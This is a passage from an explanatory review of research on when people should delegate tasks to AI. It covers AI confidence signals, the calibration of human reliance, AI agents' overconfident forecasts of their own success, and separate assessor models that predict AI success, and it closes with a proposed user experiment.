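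Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they had 100 chances to learn what the AI's confidence numbers meant. Few users get this much feedback. An AUC of 0.99 is far above the 0.75 to 0.78 that Steyvers and colleagues measured in language models. When the AUC was 0.76, participants were only 2 points more accurate than when the AI's confidence carried no information.

The theory also explains why matching the wording to the AI's confidence didn't improve people's exam answers. If a person does worse than the AI even on the questions where its confidence is lowest, they should always accept its answer, however accurate its confidence is.

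### Probabilities and explanations

Many systems give reasons instead of a probability. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on puzzles where people had to find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Each group of 20 people saw the AI's answers to ten puzzles, six right and four wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who also saw its probability for each option found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a written explanation.

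The apparent advantage for probabilities is based on small counts, about 30 recoveries against 13, out of 80 chances in each group. Differences between the four groups that had AI help just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the explanations and a specialised puzzle-solving network produced the probabilities, so one group's mistakes may have been easier to spot regardless of the display. Overall accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

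On questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, explanations helped people more than probabilities did. ChatGPT-5 supplied both, and 60% of its answers were right. People who saw its explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for those who saw its probabilities and 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. The explanations helped mainly by persuading people to accept correct answers. People accepted correct answers 89% of the time with explanations and 55% of the time with probabilities.

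Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best display depends on the task. A reader can check an argument about a logic question line by line, but a verbal account of a visual pattern is easy to believe even though it is hard to follow. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, explanations of the visual puzzles raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy.

In other studies, explanations have not made people better at rejecting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

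Explaining the AI's uncertainty may not help either. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people checked factual claims with an AI that gave a verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage. Some also saw which parts of the evidence had affected its certainty, some saw which parts had affected its verdict, and the rest got no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the type of explanation made no difference to how much people relied on the AI, whether it was certain or not. All three groups could read the evidence, which may have made the explanations unnecessary.

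The wording in that experiment also shows how a confidence figure can be confusing. One message said that the AI had judged a claim false "with 31% certainty". If the only possible verdicts are true and false, a careful reader could conclude that the claim is probably true.

### Learning the wrong thing from a good number

People may also learn poorly from an accurate confidence signal. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells with feedback, then judged another 100, seeing an AI's verdict after each, and finally judged 180 without help. The AI was right about 94% of the time.

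One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. A second saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Only the first group became better calibrated. Its calibration error, measured here as an average squared gap, fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

Novices tend to be too sure of themselves, and almost half of their early estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. The cautious AI gave them a better example, and they copied its general caution. But they didn't learn which cells deserved more doubt, and their ability to tell blasts from other cells improved no more than the other groups' did.

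This experiment measured people's confidence in their own judgements after the AI was removed, not their forecasts of the AI's success. That confidence still matters for delegation, because people have to compare the AI's chances with their own. But the result is not a reason for developers to understate an AI's accuracy in a display. A number that was too low would mislead someone deciding whether to accept the AI's answer, just as low confidence misled people when the puzzle-solving AI was right.

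### Asking an AI that is nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines how people respond when an AI answers fluently but should have expressed doubt. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always say "I don't know". The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

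Without the AI, participants said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second. When they could ask the AI, the figures were 6% and 3%. The third experiment made this comparison with no money at stake. Average confidence rose from 30% to 76% with the AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Other participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. Those with the AI were 74% confident on average, so it made sense that they nearly always answered. But only about 17% of their answers were right, and they lost around 6 cents per question, compared with 1 to 3 cents for people without the AI. They had overestimated their chance of being right, which an honest confidence signal might have corrected.

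The experiments deliberately used a kind of question where the AI was weak, so the results don't show that using AI makes people worse off in general. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got the easier questions right, although all three failed the hardest. The experiments do show that people barely adjusted to this weakness. In the third experiment, putting money at stake made people a little more careful, reducing the number of questions they asked the AI from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six.

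These are also the only experiments in this section that recorded a choice made before people saw the AI's answer. In the first four of the five, participants first decided whether to ask the AI. That is close to delegation, although they could still reject its answer. In the studies of confidence signals, people saw the signal and the answer together, so the researchers measured whether people accepted an answer, not whether they would hand over the task.

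### Confidence before the work starts

A person deciding whether to delegate a task needs to know the AI's confidence before it starts. The model has no finished answer at that point, so it can't base its confidence on the answer's probability and has to predict its success from a description of the task.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The agents tried to solve 100 programming problems that required changes to several files. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, after seeing the finished code, or after looking for bugs in it.

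| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

In the paper's best-known comparison, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate after it was shown the finished code, but achieved only 22%. Its earlier forecasts were even further off, averaging 99%. A user who believed those earlier forecasts would have delegated every task, even if they required at least a 95% chance of success.

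The forecasts made before the work had slightly higher AUCs than the estimates made afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the model's confidence, while a bare description prompts it to reason about possible failures. But with only 100 tasks, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for the AUC of Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts ran from 0.49 to 0.78, so they may have been no better than chance.

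Users could learn to discount the AI's stated confidence, but this would only correct their forecasts on average. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of whether its finished work was correct, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the estimates were only slightly better than chance at separating successes from failures (AUC 0.58), so the rescaled forecasts were close to 35% for every task.

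*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that newer models generally weren't better than older ones at forecasting their own success on shorter programming tasks. The exception was Claude, whose newer models were less overconfident and better at predicting which tasks they could do. The study also offered models nine contracts in a row, each for a task they had a 50% chance of solving. An accepted contract earned a dollar if the model succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing.

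Even Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly just became more cautious with experience. Its AUC didn't improve, so it got no better at telling which tasks it would succeed at. All the models' decisions were roughly sensible given their forecasts, but like the people answering film questions, they chose badly because they overestimated how often they would succeed.

The newest models in these two studies are GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. More recent models solve many more programming tasks, which would shrink the gap between their forecasts and their success rates even if they were just as optimistic. Solving more tasks wouldn't make them any better at predicting which ones they will fail.

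None of the experiments in this section tested whether a confidence signal reduces all-or-nothing adoption. In theory, an accurate forecast for each type of task should help a lot. The manager in the earlier maths example gave the AI everything because its success on hard tasks made them expect 96% on easy ones. A display showing 66% for both would contradict that expectation, and the manager could split the tasks correctly without trying the AI on each type. But if the AI's forecasts were 35 points too high, as GPT-5.2-Codex's were, the display would show near-certain success on both types, and a manager who believed it would still hand over everything.

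### How much there is to gain

People with good information about the AI still need to know how good they are themselves. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) had 732 people estimate the chance that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Some of them saw an AI's estimate for half the photographs. The researchers had selected photographs on which the AI was well calibrated. They told participants this, and that the AI was better than the average person but not as good as the best.

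The AI's estimates raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65%, but 68% of those who had the AI's help would have done better by copying it. When working alone, about four in five participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points.

People who judged their own accuracy well gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Overconfident people gained less mainly because they ignored the AI when it was right, and underconfident people mainly because they followed it when it was wrong.

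The AI also narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers by 34%. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would have narrowed by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated about their own ability, because the weakest performers were often the most mistaken about theirs. The 61% figure is a projection from their statistical model; they didn't train anyone to be better calibrated and measure the result.

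In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) estimated what people lose by giving an AI's evidence the wrong weight. They used existing data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. The AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave its evidence only about 29% of the weight they should have. At that weight, evidence that should move someone from 50% to 95% sure of an answer would move them to only about 70%.

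This is the opposite of what Steyvers and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. Kong and colleagues report that people treated the strong and weak models almost alike. The same moderate trust is too high for a model that is right half the time and too low for one that is right much more often. A signal that raised trust in both models would therefore help users of the stronger one but lead users of the weaker one to overtrust it even more.

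A user can also misuse an accurate confidence figure. Suppose a person and an equally capable AI are each 80% sure of the same answer. If their evidence is independent, the person should now be 94% sure. If the person had already considered half of the AI's evidence, the right figure is about 86%. Someone who ignores the overlap counts that evidence twice, and displaying the AI's confidence doesn't show how much overlap there is.

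In a simulation, giving GPT-4o's evidence the right weight made its users about 2.6 points more accurate. For Llama-3.1-8b, it made almost no difference. Having the AI at all improved accuracy about eight times as much as learning to trust GPT-4o correctly. But these are averages for questions where every mistake counts equally, and a few points of accuracy can matter a great deal when an error affects a patient or a client.

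In Gans's model, too, better confidence signals help most when the AI is barely good enough for the user's purposes, because the user then has many tasks to hold back that are better done another way. The number of these tasks falls as the AI improves, but a user who needs near-perfect results will still have many of them long after a more tolerant user can safely delegate everything.

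## Whether a separate model that predicts success can help

Unlike an AI's own confidence, an assessor's forecast comes from a separate model. That model usually sees only the task, so a user could read the forecast before deciding whether to delegate. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, define an assessor as an estimate

$$\hat R(r\mid\pi,\mu)\approx\Pr(R(\pi,\mu)=r),$$

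where π describes the AI, μ describes the task and *r* is the result. If an answer can only be right or wrong, the estimate for "right" is a forecast of success, which the delegation rule calls *p*.

An assessor can use human difficulty as one feature among many and learn from the AI's past results how much weight to give it. People who project human difficulty onto the AI set that weight before they have seen any results. An assessor would have given human difficulty almost no weight when predicting how the August 2023 version of ChatGPT would do on school maths.

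### From past results to a forecast

To build an assessor, a developer first runs the AI on several thousand tasks with known answers and records which ones it gets right. The developer then describes each task in numbers, for example with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Next, the developer trains an ordinary statistical classifier on most of the tasks to predict the AI's success from these numbers, and tests it on the rest. For a new task, the classifier estimates the probability of success without the AI having to attempt it.

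In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used ratings that a person can read. They wrote scales running from 0 to 5 or more for 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, specialist knowledge and understanding what other people believe, and another scale for how hard the answer is to guess. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 19 scales. If an AI's ability on one scale is 2 and a question demands 4, the AI will probably fail, however high its other abilities are. This keeps the logic of the ability model but replaces the single hidden ability with 18, so an AI can be good at calculus without being good at counting mugs.

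*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists several advantages of using a separate model to predict an AI's success instead of asking the AI itself. A separate model can learn from the results of other AI systems. It can also forecast things other than correctness, such as whether an answer will be safe, and the AI doesn't have to run at all if the forecast is unfavorable enough to stop the user. Training one model both to answer well and to predict its own success can also give it conflicting goals.

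The model that predicts success is not always separate from the one that answers. *IntroLM* (2026) trains a language model to estimate the quality of its own answer from the prompt alone, before writing it. Other systems inspect the finished answer. That makes the prediction easier, but *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) excludes such systems from its tests of assessors. An assessor that never sees the answer can't be misled by a persuasive one, and it can avoid the need to generate the answer.

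A separate model, or assessor, isn't necessarily more accurate than a model's own confidence. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2022 experiment by Zhou and others in which versions of GPT-3 put messy data into a standard format. For the largest version, the model's own confidence had a Brier score of 0.096, while the assessor's forecasts scored 0.125 (lower is better).

The assessor was still useful for avoiding attempts that were likely to fail. Rejecting every task with a forecast chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the right answers, which raised accuracy on the remaining tasks from 55% to 69%. These figures imply that about 4% of the rejected tasks would have succeeded, so the forecasts for those tasks were a little too pessimistic. Most users have the harder problem of separating tasks with a 60% chance of success from tasks with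 a 90% chance.

### What a split of 1,000 tasks gains

Suppose an AI would get 80% of 1,000 tasks right, and a person has a 70% chance of getting each one right. An assessor marks 600 tasks as safe and 400 as doubtful. The AI gets 95% of the safe tasks right (570) and 57.5% of the doubtful ones (230).

Giving the AI every task produces 800 right answers, and giving it none produces 700. If the AI does the safe tasks and the person does the doubtful ones, they get 570 + 280 = 850, which is 50 more than if the AI does everything.

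The assessor in this example has an AUC of 0.78. The gain shrinks quickly if it sorts less well, even though the AI would still get 800 tasks right in every row:

| AI right on the 600 safe tasks | AI right on the 400 doubtful tasks | Assessor's AUC | Right answers after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57.5% | 0.78 | 850 |
| 90% | 65% | 0.69 | 820 |
| 86% | 71% | 0.61 | 796 |

In the last row, the AI is slightly better than the person even on the doubtful tasks, so a user who takes "doubtful" to mean "do it yourself" gets four fewer answers right. Giving the user a probability would prevent this mistake if they also knew their own chance of success.

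The person does 400 tasks by hand to get the extra 50 right answers, or eight tasks for each one. That is worthwhile if a mistake could harm a client, but someone who uses AI mainly to save effort could reasonably accept 800 right answers.

The result also depends on the person being equally good at safe and doubtful tasks. Suppose they would get 80% of the safe tasks right but only 55% of the doubtful ones, which is still 700 correct in total. Splitting the tasks then gives 570 + 220 = 790 correct, ten fewer than the AI would get alone.

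### How well assessors sort tasks

The newest of these results comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (July 2026), which tested a predictor that reads a model's internal activity while the model reasons about a logic question. After the first 48 tokens (words or parts of words), before the model had stated an answer, the predictor had an AUC of 0.758. Only 45 of the 412 answers in this test were wrong, so the figure is imprecise.

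Across different questions, a predictor that used only features of the question did about as well as one that used the model's internal activity. The internal activity therefore mostly showed which questions were hard for the model, and an outside assessor can learn that too. But it also helped distinguish between two attempts at the same question, which an assessor that sees only the question can't do because it has to give both attempts the same forecast.

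Zhou and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 15 language models including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. They compared their ratings with two other ways of describing a question. They tested each assessor on questions like those in its training data, and on whole tasks and whole benchmarks left out of that data. The table gives average AUCs, weighted toward the more accurate models.

| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
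|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the 19 scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text, read by a language model trained for the purpose | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Forecasts based on the ratings were also well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. The other two assessors had errors of about 0.12 on the new benchmarks. People in the maths experiment also estimated ChatGPT's average accuracy correctly, but they were far worse at telling which questions it would get right than an assessor with an AUC of 0.75 or more.

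Results on a single exam are much less encouraging. PredictaBoard paired 41 language models with 12 kinds of assessor, all of which made predictions from the text of the question, and tested them on thousands of questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. In most of the 492 pairs, the assessor's predictions were close to chance, and the best pairs had AUCs near 0.7.

Better features explain only part of the difference between these results. Even the crude word embeddings reached an AUC of 0.81 on Zhou and colleagues' familiar tasks, which were of 63 very different kinds. Much of a high AUC on such a mixture probably comes from recognising that some kinds of task are easier for the AI than others. This helps someone deciding whether to use AI for grammar or for travel plans, but is much less useful to an accountant who wants to know which three of 50 tax questions the AI will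 get wrong.

PredictaBoard also measures how many tasks a user could delegate without exceeding a chosen error rate. In the 1,000-task example, a user who tolerates 20% errors can delegate everything, and one who tolerates 5% can delegate the 600 safe tasks. Without the assessor, the second user couldn't delegate anything. With real models on MMLU-Pro, the best pairs let users delegate a good share of the questions at a 20% error rate, but that share fell sharply at 10% and 5%. These assessors were therefore least useful to the people who most need one, those whose mistakes have serious consequences.

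### Unfamiliar tasks and new models

An assessor learns from past results, so it is least reliable when the task or the AI is new. When Zhou and colleagues moved to new benchmarks, the AUC for predicting GPT-4o's success fell from 0.88 to 0.83, but for o1, the most accurate model in the test, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. They suggest that their collection had too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail. Current models are stronger, so an assessor for them would need to learn from harder questions.

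A new model also has no record of past results. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) tried to avoid retesting each new model from scratch. They used the results of older models to train a general assessor, which predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. They then gave the assessor the new question and the new model's results on about 100 reference questions. In one of their two collections of questions, they trained the assessor on results from OpenAI's earlier models and tested its predictions for four versions of GPT-4.

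On familiar kinds of question, this assessor did almost as well as assessors built separately for each new model from that model's results on about 26,000 questions. Choosing the 100 reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods, and using more than 100 brought little improvement.

When the researchers held back a whole kind of question, such as arithmetic or questions about causes, both types of assessor got worse, in some cases badly. Even thousands of results from the model itself didn't fix this, so the unfamiliar task was a bigger obstacle than the unfamiliar model. A short test can therefore update an assessor after a new release, but only for the kinds of work the assessor already covers. Its forecasts are least reliable when users try something new, which is when they will most want one.

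Assessors can also learn patterns that make little sense. Tešić and colleagues give the example of an assessor that predicts success when a task demands a little or a lot of some ability, but failure when it demands a moderate amount. The developer may have had too few examples of moderate demand. Tešić and colleagues prefer models in which the chance of success rises as ability increases relative to demand, which rules out such patterns.

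That restriction is sensible for a single, well-defined demand, such as the number of steps in a calculation. Applying it to overall human difficulty would repeat the mistake people make when they project that difficulty onto AI. An odd pattern may be real jaggedness in the AI's abilities or an accident of the data, and only new results can show which.

### Advising the user or allocating the tasks

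A developer can show a forecast to users and let them decide, or have the system use it to send some cases to the AI and the others to a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared the two approaches in a fact-checking experiment, and a version from August 2026 contains further analysis.

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false and earned a 35-cent bonus for each correct judgement. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers used its own probability that each statement was true, calibrated against the actual results. The study therefore tests allocation by an AI's calibrated confidence rather than by a separate model that predicts success, but it involves the same choice between advising and allocating.

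In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. When that probability was between 33% and 69%, they were right more often than the AI would have been alone. At 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When the AI was more certain than that range, they would have done better by copying it.

The researchers used these results to design the second stage, in which new participants worked under several arrangements in random order:

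| Arrangement | Correct | Average time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

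The time is the average over all statements, and statements the AI decided count as zero. The full-automation row is a calculation, since it needs no participants.

Allocation beat advice by 2.6 percentage points and more than halved the work. Almost all of the benefit came from letting the AI handle the cases it was confident about. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases added almost nothing, because a probability near 50% carries little information.

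People went wrong mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. When participants were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have made them 1.7 points more accurate, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would have added only 0.1. These people therefore needed better forecasts of their own success, since better forecasts of the AI's success would have helped them very little.

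The balance may differ for professionals. Agarwal and others found earlier that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's information but did not overrate their own, possibly because experts know their abilities but distrust outside advice. If so, a credible assessor might help a radiologist more than it would help an amateur fact-checker.

Dividing statements between people and an AI can add less when the AI is better. The August 2026 version repeats the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access, assuming people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol alone is right on 86.4% of statements. If people made every decision after seeing its probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best allocation would reach 86.7% by sending people 139 of every 1,000 statements, a gain of three or four right answers over Sol alone.

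Some of the remaining errors come from faulty official answers. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and judged that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. An assessor trained on labels based on such answers would learn to predict the labels' errors along with the AI's.

### What an allocating system has to know

Nalisnick and colleagues consider a system that sorts cases into groups, has a calibrated estimate of the person's accuracy for each group, and tries to assign each case to whoever is likelier to be right, the person or the AI. They show that, leaving aside ties, the system makes the fewest possible errors if and only if no group mixes cases where the person is likelier to be right with cases where the AI is. The estimates needn't be exact for each case, as long as they correctly identify which of the two is likelier to be right.

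In the earlier example, the AI was right on 57.5% of the 400 doubtful tasks, but that average could come from 200 tasks at 90% and 200 at 25%. In that case, giving the AI the first 200 and the person the rest would produce 180 + 140 = 320 right answers, while giving all 400 to the person would produce 280. The assessor's forecast of 57.5% was perfectly calibrated for the group, but following it would produce 40 fewer right answers than splitting the tasks.

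Finer sorting can only help so much when people know things the system doesn't. Suppose an office worker replies to customers and can use an AI that would write a suitable reply to any customer 80% of the time. The worker succeeds 95% of the time with customers they know and 55% of the time with strangers. If half of the customers are strangers, the worker's average is 75%. A system that can't tell which customers the worker knows will give every message to the AI, and 80% of the replies will be suitable. The best division would give the AI only the messages from strangers, which would raise that to 87.5%.

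More data about the messages won't recover the lost 7.5 points. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the person or the system is better. As a person's expertise becomes more detailed, the system has to learn more about where that person is right. Eventually it may learn enough to make the person's contribution unnecessary.

This is the best argument for advice. A worker who sees the system's 80% forecast and makes the decision can keep messages from customers they know and hand over those from strangers. But an overconfident worker who expects to succeed with everyone will keep every message and get only 75% right, which is worse than automatic allocation. Advice therefore works better when people have important private information and know their own limits. The fact-checkers had little private information and were poor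 at judging their limits.

Allocation also requires records of the person's successes and failures, and information about how serious the consequences of an error would be. A company may have such records for its staff, but an ordinary chatbot user usually hasn't kept any.

### A test with ordinary users

The studies of assessors checked forecasts against stored results, and Agarwal and colleagues showed people the AI's own probability. None of these studies gave an assessor's forecasts to ordinary users who were choosing what to delegate, so we can only infer from these results whether such forecasts would reduce projection or all-or-nothing adoption.

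A direct test could adapt the maths experiments of Dreyfuss and Raux. The researchers would first record a real AI's answers and then choose four types of problem: easy for both people and the AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for the AI. How hard people found a problem would then not predict whether the AI solved it, so any influence it had on participants' forecasts would be a mistake.

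One group would get no forecasts, a second would learn only the AI's average accuracy, a third would see an assessor's forecast for every problem, and a fourth would have the system allocate the problems for them. The second group matters because seeing any number can change people's general opinion of an AI, which was a rival explanation for the results of the adoption experiment. If the assessor's forecasts help people sort tasks, the third group should divide the problems better than the second.

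Participants would forecast the AI's success before and after seeing the assessor's forecasts, and again on new problems without the assessor. If their last forecasts still followed how hard the problems are for people, they would have read the assessor's numbers without changing how they think about AI. The researchers would also record how many people gave the AI all four types of problem or none, how many answers were right and how long the work took.

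The test would have to be fairly large. If a third of participants gave the AI everything when they had no forecast, as they did with Morgan, about 80 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. Detecting a fall half that size would take about 360 per group.

One part of the test should give participants problems unlike any the assessor was trained on, without telling them so. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that people may assume a system is safe when it is only safer. Participants who had learned to rely on the assessor's good forecasts for familiar problems might follow its bad forecasts just as readily, and could make worse choices than people who had only their own guesses.
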